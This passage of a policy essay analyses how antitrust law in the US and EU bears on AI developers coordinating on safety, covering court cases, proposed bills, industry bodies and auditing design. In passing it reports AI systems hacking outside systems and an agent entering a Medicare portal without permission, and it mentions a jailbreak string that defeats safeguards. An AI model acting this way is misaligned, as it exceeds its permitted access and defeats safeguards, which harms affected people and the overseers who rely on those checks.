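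The worry that low bids would lead to unsafe designs was reasonable, because clients cannot easily see how carefully an engineer checked the calculations, and most people who cross a bridge had no part in hiring its designer. But in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the defense without deciding whether low bids had that effect. Congress had already chosen competition by passing the Sherman Act, so an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was bad for its customers. The Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It also pointed out that cars, drugs and aircraft parts can kill people if they are badly made, so accepting the defense would have exempted much of the economy.

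The ruling left room for professional rules that help competition. AI developers could defend a common safety test by showing that it helps buyers tell safe models from unsafe ones, as the trusted certificate did in Akerlof's market. They would find it much harder to defend an agreement by arguing that customers should not yet have the more capable models they want.

Unfortunately, that argument is the one that fits catastrophic risks, since most of the victims would not be customers. Antitrust law is therefore most receptive to safety agreements where the market already provides some pressure for safety. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI and antitrust, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is so large and would fall on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out.

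### The dentists who stopped teeth whitening

A licensing board can break antitrust law even if a state created it. In North Carolina, dentists elected six of the eight members of the state dental board. In the 2000s, non-dentists began whitening teeth in salons and shopping malls for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters telling the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, and the non-dentists stopped whitening teeth.

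When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged the board, the board claimed the immunity that states have from antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). A board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates has this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. A state official from outside the market must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions, and must actually review their substance.

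This would matter for AI if a state let a private body decide which models could be sold. A board that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled could claim immunity only if a state official reviewed its decisions. SAFA would have a weaker claim than the dentists did, because it would have no state charter.

Federal supervision can also protect an SRO, but mainly where the agency actually oversees the conduct. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas securities dealers and refused to explain why. The SEC had no power to review that decision, and in 1963 the Supreme Court held the exchange liable. In 1975 the Court found the exchange's fixed commissions immune because Congress had given the SEC authority over them and the SEC had used it. A body like FINRA for AI would probably have some of the same protection, but SAFA would have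 none because it has no supervisor.

### Four agreements AI developers might make

Sharing reports of vulnerabilities is the easiest agreement to defend. Suppose OpenAI finds that a string of odd characters makes its model ignore its safeguards, and that the same trick works on Claude and Gemini. Telling Anthropic and Google makes their products safer and doesn't stop anyone from selling anything. But if the report also includes a launch date or a list of affected customers, it could help the companies avoid competing. Singh notes that, in the Justice Department's view, exchanging information can break the law even without price fixing. An independent administrator could remove those details before passing the report on, which is one of the safeguards Abbott (2026) suggests in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*.

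A common test also carries fairly little antitrust risk. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, considers shared testing methods and incident categories ordinarily good for competition. Since 2004, federal law has required courts to judge the standards work of standards organizations under the rule of reason, and has limited damages to actual losses if the organization notifies the government. To qualify, an organization needs open and balanced procedures, consensus decisions and a way to appeal. SAFA might not qualify if it left open-weight developers out of writing the rules. The law protects only the organization, not its members, so Google could still owe triple damages for misusing a vote. The boiler and steel conduit cases show why a company might be tempted to do so.

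An agreement not to release models that fail the test is harder to defend. Each company can adopt that policy by itself, but if the companies promise it to one another, they are agreeing to keep some products off the market. They could answer that the agreement affects only unsafe products. A court would probably ask whether the test is objective and whether it covers companies that had no say in it.

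In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a complaint from the maker of a gas burner that had twice failed the American Gas Association's tests. The maker alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that gas companies refused to supply gas for any burner the association had not approved. The Court let the case proceed because customers could not use the burner without gas. A similar case might arise in AI if cloud companies agreed not to run any model that had failed SAFA's tests.

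Felstead describes a more cautious arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders any pause. That is easier to defend than a pact among the developers. But under a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed, when one company's model fails, other companies also pause work on similar models. A competitor would then have to stop even though its own model had not failed a test, which looks much more like a limit on output.

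### Jointly slowing development

An agreement to develop AI more slowly is the hardest of the four because it openly limits output. It could also be very profitable. Suppose two developers each launch a new model every six months, at $2 billion per launch, mostly to avoid losing customers to the other. If they agree to launch once a year, each saves $2 billion a year and neither loses market share. They would save this money even if their models posed no danger.

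Felstead warns that a court could treat such a pause as illegal per se. A reliable pause needs a clear promise, a way to check compliance and a penalty for cheating, but each of these is evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to prosecute.

The per se rule is not quite automatic. Felstead cites the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on televised college football for the rule against output limits, but the Court applied the rule of reason in that case because college sports cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things. AI developers could similarly argue that customers will not trust advanced models unless the whole industry slows down. That argument would be hard to make when more than a billion people already use AI, and the NCAA lost its case even under the rule of reason.

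A company can still slow down on its own. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It was also delaying the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter wait probably reflects how much time a company is willing to lose when its competitors haven't committed to waiting.

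If Congress required the longer wait, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies can also jointly ask Congress for such a law with little antitrust risk.

### When Chinese firms copy American models

Information sharing is harder to judge when the same information protects both the public and the companies' profits. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that Chinese firms were copying their models on an industrial scale through distillation, the training of a new model on an existing model's answers. The copiers disguised their identities and could release the resulting models with open weights, which would let anyone who downloaded one remove its safeguards.

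Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), told Congress that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that copying had helped cut the lead to four to six months. A copier who divides questions for the models among three companies may look like an ordinary customer to each. The companies would therefore catch more copying if they shared information such as suspicious network addresses, or coded versions of the questions that can be matched without revealing the text.

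FMF members have cautiously shared some information on how to spot copying. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. Competition and personal rivalry may also explain some of this reluctance.

Developers have a large commercial motive to delay copies of their models. Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion a month until a cheap copy appears and $600 million a month afterward. Delaying the copy by two months is worth $800 million to the developer, even if the copy could never help anyone build a weapon. Because the companies benefit whether or not the security concern is real, their benefit cannot be used to judge the cooperation.

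The effect on competition depends more on what companies do with the information they share. If each company receives a warning and decides for itself whether to close an account, competition mostly survives. If they all agree to refuse service to anyone on a common list, a startup that one of them wrongly suspects could lose every major supplier in a day. The startup should at least be able to see the accusation and have someone outside the companies hear its response. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no small companies as members, so its warnings may not reach the developers with the fewest security staff.

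Just Security also describes a more ambitious plan, in which American companies would agree to release their most capable new models at first only to trusted partners. One company acting alone would achieve little, because a copier could use another company's model. But the companies would jointly decide which customers could buy their best products, and the large firms in Project Glasswing would be more likely to qualify than their smaller competitors.

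### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

On September 12, 2026, Amodei publicly raised the question of antitrust in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, and acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support. The government would not have to join the companies' talks, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

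Sam Altman of OpenAI, who matched Amodei's promise to let in outside evaluators, agreed that the companies needed to slow down but added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption." He is probably right about the evaluators, because two companies can each let them in without limiting what either sells. But that reasoning doesn't cover Amodei's limits on the rate of progress, which could restrict what the companies sell.

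On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported the proposals in Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support.

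The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. The hard part will be proving an agreement. Musk's whole reply, "Dario is right," endorses an opinion without promising to do anything. Amodei's statement that some coordination needed government support also suggests that the companies had not yet made a deal. But competitors can accept a public invitation through their actions, so evidence that they later changed their schedules together would make the case much stronger.

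If ten million subscribers paid $240 a year and a slowdown made the service worth 5% less, they would lose $120 million a year, or $360 million once damages are tripled. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

The waiver Amodei requested would not block a suit like this one, because an administration can promise not to prosecute but cannot take away subscribers' right to sue. Only Congress can do that, either through a new law or through an existing one that lets officials protect an agreement. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

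### The Schiff–Banks bill

Some lawmakers had already proposed one. On July 23, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate, and two House members introduced a companion bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage, but the bill would also cover several risks unrelated to China.

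Just Security lists six categories of risk, including theft or copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security, help with biological or cyber weapons, and a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or turn it off. Companies could share information about these risks and help one another address them. They could also agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they told the Justice Department first.

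A company that relied on the bill would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to keep what it learned from being used for other purposes. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law, or even conduct that met the bill's conditions if it was likely to make the risks worse. Representative Bob Latta's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, is worded as a direct exemption and states that such cooperation "shall not be considered a violation."

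Just Security's article, written by people who helped develop the idea and support the bill, is too confident in saying that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The requirement that safety be a company's only purpose may be the bill's weakest point, because hardly any delay serves only one purpose. In the earlier example, the developer who delays a copy for security reasons also gains $800 million. A strict court would deny protection to almost everyone, while a lenient one would accept any plausible safety memo. A more useful test would be whether the companies would have needed the same restriction if it earned them nothing.

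The bill also requires companies to give notice of a joint delay but not to get approval for it, so a small developer could lose months of sales before the Justice Department decided whether to object. Requiring the companies to publish the reason for the delay and an end date would help, with exceptions for details that could assist an attacker.

The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and FastDemocracy (2026), which tracks legislation, showed no further action as of late August. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill since.

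### Guidance instead of an exemption

The FTC and the Justice Department could reduce the uncertainty without a new law by explaining which agreements they would not challenge. They issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. In February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover, including data sharing and new technologies.

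The answers conflicted. Abbott wanted "safe harbors," descriptions of conduct the agencies would not normally challenge, for joint research and for safety tests with objective goals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, also asked for guidance on AI safety. The American Antitrust Institute recommended against any safe harbors and objected to the old guidelines' suggestion that enforcement might discourage useful cooperation.

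The objection has some merit, since companies have an interest in exaggerating how much the law forbids. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer in private practice, concludes that developers have more room to coordinate than the waiver debate suggests. But companies can fear litigation even where the law favors them. In 2014 the agencies found that companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust should not prevent legitimate sharing, and 20 months later Congress wrote that protection into law. The law covers ordinary cybersecurity but does not clearly extend to most AI risks.

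In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts to a question about slowing AI for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of anticompetitive standards that industries had defended as safety measures. Another worried that agencies that began weighing competition against safety might soon have to weigh it against every other political goal. The same expert thought the engineers' case might forbid such weighing.

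Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption a "ruse." They favor structuring safety talks without an exemption until Washington has better leadership. The charge fits a broad exemption better than the narrow waiver Amodei described. Still, companies that want only to exchange vulnerability reports or agree on a test do not need permission to slow down together, and Congress could protect those activities without addressing joint slowdowns.

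### Review letters and defense agreements

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. This can take months, but during the COVID-19 pandemic the department approved several plans for distributing medical supplies much faster. SAFA could submit its membership rules and testing procedures before it opens. Customers and state attorneys general could still sue after a favorable letter, and the department could change its mind, but a refusal would be a useful warning.

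Companies that do joint research can also limit any damages to actual losses by notifying the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. But Felstead notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the law excludes agreements to restrict output, and proposes that Congress amend it to allow temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger.

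The Defense Production Act gives more protection. Under this 1950 law, which Thomas would use to start an AI regulator, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies after finding a possible direct threat to the national defense. A government official must call and chair the meetings, and someone must keep a full transcript. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense in federal and state antitrust cases, including private ones, unless they acted to break antitrust law.

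The government used this process in 2020 to coordinate supplies of masks and medicines. An agreement to stop cyberattacks on power stations would easily qualify under the law. A general slowdown would be much harder to justify, especially to an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China. Amodei also suggested that officials need not attend the talks, but under this law the companies could not meet without them.

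| Route | Protection | Could it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions, but nothing against private or state lawsuits | In theory, though approval is unlikely |
| Joint research notification | Actual rather than triple damages | No |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defense against federal, state and private antitrust claims | Possibly, if officials treat it as a defense measure |
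| Schiff–Banks bill, not yet law | A defense the company must prove | Yes, for the listed risks and after notice |

### European law

An American waiver would not protect companies in the European Union, where all the leading developers do business. EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but its treaty exempts those that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and the companies do not eliminate competition. Since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the EU therefore has no waiver to give.

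The European Commission can give companies informal advice without granting a formal exemption. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to drug makers that were cooperating to prevent shortages of hospital medicines. AI developers could ask for a similar letter.

Constantin notes that the Commission's only safe harbor for standards among competitors covers sustainability, such as an agreement to use less packaging. Its conditions would suit AI safety tests well. Any competitor can help write the standard, nobody has to adopt it, and those who do may exceed it. The companies may exchange only the sensitive information they need, and outsiders must be able to use the standard on fair terms. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies it covers must have no more than a fifth of the market. The founders of SAFA would probably exceed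 that share, so they would have to show that customers would not pay much more or get a worse product. A common test might meet that condition, but a joint slowdown would have trouble, since it is meant to delay better models.

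## Telling an assurance body from a cartel: tests applied to current proposals

A lawsuit can establish that an industry body broke antitrust law, but often only years later and without settling whether the body made anyone safer. To judge a body such as SAFA sooner, outsiders can start with its charter, which should show who can join, who picks the inspectors and who can overrule the members. After a year or two, its decisions will be better evidence.

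### Ten design features

In the table, evidence is strong if it comes from a randomized experiment or many studies that mostly agree. It is moderate if it comes from well-documented cases with other possible explanations, and weak if it is mainly reasoning.

| Feature | Failure it prevents | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry on published criteria | Members keep out competitors, as many guilds did | Strong that entry barriers raise prices, weak that publishing the criteria is enough | More applicants to screen, and more people with access to secrets |
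| Costs scaled to size | A testing bill that Google would barely notice closes a startup | Weak: mostly arithmetic | Large members subsidize their competitors |
| Independent majority on the board | Members protect a custom that benefits them all | Moderate: Nasdaq's dealers dominated their own regulator, but the reforms changed several things at once | Directors who know less about the technology |
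| Standards as floors | Members agree that nobody will do better than the standard | Moderate: carmakers admitted such an agreement on diesel, but nobody has shown that it delayed cleaner cars | A company that exceeds the floor may bear the cost alone |
| Inspectors not chosen by the inspected | Lenient audits | Strong: the Gujarat experiment, though it covered only pollution in one state | A central fund, and less reason for inspectors to be quick or cheap |
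| Published results | The body hides failures or favors its founders | Moderate: public data exposed the Nasdaq custom, but nuclear plants improved while their ratings stayed secret | Can help attackers and make staff less candid |
| Real penalties | Careless companies join for the good name | Moderate: Responsible Care, and a comparison of four trade programs | A penalty that deters a large company could ruin a small one |
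| A supervisor able to act alone | The body ignores whatever its members prefer to ignore | Moderate: the NASD brought more cases once the SEC was concerned, but the SEC had missed the problem for years | Political interference |
| Narrow antitrust protection | Fear of lawsuits stops useful warnings, or a broad exemption allows a joint slowdown | Weak: mainly companies' own accounts and a few court cases | Some useful agreements remain legally risky |
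| An expiry date | A privilege outlasts its justification | Weak: guilds lasted for centuries, but an expiry date might not have ended them | A deadline for lobbying, and less reason to invest in testing |

Some of these features make others more necessary, so a body shouldn't be judged by how many it has. Strict inspections and heavy penalties help a body protect the public, but they would also help a cartel. A body with every feature except open entry could still shut out competitors, as guilds did. The FMF lacks most of these features but is fairly harmless, because no company needs its approval. Entry rules therefore matter most just before a body gains the power to keep models off the market.

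Independent assignment of inspectors is probably the best feature to adopt first, because it has the strongest evidence and needs no new law. An expiry date can wait until membership becomes compulsory, since companies can leave a voluntary body.

### Signs that appear only in operation

If an assurance body has never failed or delayed a founder's model, it may be lenient, or founders may be running the same tests privately and submitting only the models that pass, which also benefits the public. If the body published each model's first result and what the developer changed afterward, outsiders could see whether testing had ever set a founder back, for example by delaying a launch.

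Founders' and outsiders' models should pass at similar rates on similar evidence, but for years there will be too few models to reliably tell an honest body from a biased one. Suppose an honest body fails 10% of all models, while a biased one fails 30% of outsiders' models. If each reviews ten outsiders' models, the honest body has a 7% chance of failing three or more, and the biased one has a 15% chance of failing at most one.

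Similar pass rates can also hide bias. If small companies expect harsh treatment, they may submit only their safest models, most of which will pass. Comparing what approved models do after release is more informative. If outsiders' models cause fewer serious incidents than founders' models for the same amount of use, the outsiders probably had to meet a higher standard.

Standards should rise after an incident, and any new rule should address what went wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, stricter rules for isolating security tests would have made sense. Requiring every developer to employ fifty safety engineers would mainly burden small companies and might not prevent another break-in, even though it would also look like progress.

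The last sign is whether safety improves on a measure the body doesn't control. One candidate is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. In December 2025, its *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that more companies had evaluated their models for severe risks, but that outside reviews were "far from independent." The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that by July 2026 five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

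If those complaints disappeared after SAFA opened, that would be mildly encouraging. But companies can improve their grades partly by writing better documents, so a measure of actual harm would be more convincing. Self-reported incidents are a poor measure because the count rises when reporting improves. Break-ins discovered by the victims would be harder to influence. Whichever measure researchers use, they should compare members with developers outside the body.

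### One failure and one delay

Suppose three large developers set up a Model Safety Council. In its first year, the council tests nine of their models and three from small companies. It fails one small company's model, delays one founder's model by three weeks, and passes the other ten.

If the council is honest and every model is equally likely to fail, there is a 25% chance that the one model it failed came from a small company rather than a founder of the council. If the council is a cartel, that chance is close to 100%. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance of a cartel should now think it is about 50%. But small companies have fewer safety staff, so their models may be riskier. If this raises the chance under an honest council from 25% to 50%, the estimated chance of a cartel should rise only to about 33%.

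The founder's delay is mild evidence of honesty. It is stronger evidence if a competitor launched first and took some of the founder's customers, and almost no evidence if the founder's data centers were not ready anyway.

The test records would be much more informative. Suppose a model passes if it completes no more than 10 of 40 hacking tasks, and the small company's model completed 14 while the founder's completed 15. It would be hard to defend letting the founder add safeguards and retake the test after three weeks but telling the small company to reapply in six months. If the small company had received the same offer but lacked the engineers to make the changes in time, the council would look honest but too demanding for small members. If the small company's model had completed 35 tasks, a longer wait could be reasonable.

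The timing of the council's decision to set the limit at 10 tasks also matters. If a founder's employee proposed it after the small company had announced its model, the case would resemble the boiler-code letter that ruined Hydrolevel. Outsiders could check the scoring by giving the test records to independent graders with the company names removed. A government tester could repeat the test, but a matching score would confirm only that the model failed, not that the council had treated both companies equally.

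The small company's bankruptcy or a price rise by the founders would attract attention but would not be much help as evidence, because either could happen whether the council was honest or not.

### Current bodies and proposals

The next table applies the ten features to two existing arrangements and two plans. "Unknown" means that public accounts do not settle the question.

| Feature | FMF | SAFA as reported | Thomas's supervised SRO | September 2026 commitments |
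|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Partly: Amazon and Meta joined later, but no small companies are members | Unknown; planners do not expect to cover Meta and many open-weight developers at first | Partly: US developers above a threshold must join, but foreign and open-weight developers have no vote | Unknown |
| Costs scaled to size | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: a levy on computing pays for the body, but not for developers' own safety staff | No shared costs |
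| Independent majority | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, by two or three seats | No joint board |
| Standards as floors | Yes: its guidance is optional | Unknown | Partly: models must pass minimum tests, but nothing forbids an agreement to stop there | Each company sets its own minimum |
| Inspectors not chosen by the inspected | No inspections | Unknown; it would accredit auditors | Yes: the body's own staff | No |
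| Published results | Research and guidance only | Unknown | Not specified | Roadmaps, but no duty to publish audits |
| Real penalties | No | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Supervisor able to act alone | No | No | Yes | No |
| Narrow antitrust protection | None | None | Partly: an exception for safety coordination, with no stated limits | None |
| Expiry date | Unknown | Unknown | Not specified | Not specified |

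None of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates requires penalties, so calling it a failed regulator would be unfair, but membership is also poor evidence that a developer's models are safe.

Most entries in SAFA's column are unknown, so it is too early to call it a cartel or a guarantor. Its charter could quickly settle most of the unknowns. The most useful details would be how a company outside the founding group can join, who assigns the auditors, and whether SAFA will publish failed tests. If the charter covers none of these, outsiders should become more suspicious, because the founders have had months to consider them.

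The September 2026 commitments do worst on the inspection test because each company hires its own auditor. The auditor's job is also unsettled. The accord calls for an auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, while the December statement refers to hiring one to "monitor model safety," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If the contracts follow the December wording, an auditor could object to controls that work as designed but are too weak.

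The accord's internal teams will also need executives who listen to them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Outsiders could reasonably ask each company how often its board committee has overruled management.

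Because the accord is voluntary, any outside pressure can come only from the possibility of later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start." According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as though the job were done. If Sacks's view prevails in Washington, the companies will have less reason to go beyond the accord.

Thomas's plan has the most features, partly because it is a detailed proposal that has never been put into practice. Its inspectors would be separate from the staff who design the tests, so nobody would inspect a model using a test they wanted to prove right. The inspectors would examine models throughout development, including those that a company uses only internally. A developer that lost a case could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

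Two parts of the plan could favor incumbents. Thomas accepts that each founding developer may need its own board seat during a transition, when the body would write its first rules. The plan also suggests that the safety officers who approve evaluations might need a license from the body. A license would make these officers personally accountable and help them find another job if they resigned over a safety dispute. But if the body issued few licenses, small companies would struggle to hire anyone who could approve a model. The body should issue licenses by open examination and publish how many applicants pass.

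### When the features conflict

Publishing a failed test can tell attackers which model to use and what to ask it, but keeping the result secret leaves the public with assurances it cannot check. On December 3, the White House reported that its task force and the six companies had "reiterated" the government's view that recent AI discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat." That may well be right, but the companies that made the discoveries have a commercial interest in keeping the public calm, and the government has reasons to avoid a panic. A few outside cryptographers with security clearances could check the claim and publish their conclusion without the details.

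The stricter an assurance body's independence rules, the fewer experts it can hire. Suppose 300 people can run a serious bioweapons evaluation and 200 of them work for developers. A rule against hiring anyone who has worked for a developer in the past three years would leave at most 100, many of whom already have jobs. A weaker rule that only bars people from judging a former employer's model would leave far more people available.

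Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers pay for shared testing tools and lend engineers to build them, while institutions with a record of serving the public interest run the evaluations. For example, RAND, a research organization with long experience of classified work, could be paired with a civil liberties group. Scholarships in return for a period of service could train more evaluators. Dividing the work between developers and evaluators is sensible, but whoever builds the tools influences what they measure, so evaluators should be free to reject or replace them.

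Independence is of little use without access to the models, which companies now grant one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues would put several years of funding and model access into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. Such a long commitment is hard to combine with an expiry date, because evaluators will not hire staff for a program that may end next year. A compulsory system could run for five years, and existing testing contracts could remain in force even if Congress let it lapse.

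Stability and measurement also conflict. Because models change quickly, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring rather than one model on one day. But Responsible Care's early visitors also checked procedures, and a company could have a good plan that did not work. Checking procedures also favors large companies, which have more people to write them. The body would do better to check procedures, run surprise tests on the models, and simplify the paperwork for small developers.

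Giving allied governments seats would also conflict with security. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. Their representatives could vote on published standards without having access to classified results, which would avoid most of the risk.

### A government regulator on the same tests

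A government agency that regulated developers directly would do well on several of the ten tests. Competitors would not vote on its rules, so it would not need an independent majority. Companies would not need antitrust protection to obey it. The agency could send its own inspectors, fine companies that broke the rules, and let developers exceed the minimum. Congress could also scale the agency's fees to company size and set an expiry date, but it could do the same for an SRO.

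A government agency acting as the only regulator would do less well on supervision. When an SRO ignores a dangerous practice, its supervisor can step in, but if the agency ignores one, the public has to rely on courts and Congress, which are slower. Open entry is not guaranteed either, because large companies can lobby the agency for rules that burden small ones. The agency can also withhold results by classifying them.

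The British government's AI Security Institute has tested and researched frontier models for three years, so a state can build real expertise. This weakens the usual argument for an SRO, which is that government pay is too low to attract the experts. But the institute built its expertise without becoming a regulator. In its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help develop good practice but does not seek to mandate requirements. Developers might be less cooperative with an institute that could fine them.

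An agency has no founders, so the behavioral tests need one change. Outsiders should ask whether the agency has ever delayed a model from a company on good terms with the president, and whether critics' models pass at similar rates. The Commerce Department showed that it would act against a large developer when it made Anthropic disable Fable 5. To judge whether that decision was fair, an outsider would need to know whether other companies' models raised the same concerns and how the department handled those models.

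Several governments are moving toward direct regulation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs. Emergency shutdowns would be a real penalty, but the monitors' independence will depend on who appoints and pays them. The paper also reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal floor. A floor is better than a ceiling for both states and companies.

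*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that, after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal without permission, the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator, rapid incident reporting and independent evaluations of models. The government expects to introduce the law in early 2027 and has not specified the penalties. No leading frontier developer is Australian, so the regulator would have little reason to protect one from competitors. But it may have less leverage, because a developer that disliked its rules would lose much less by withholding a model from Australia than by leaving the American market.
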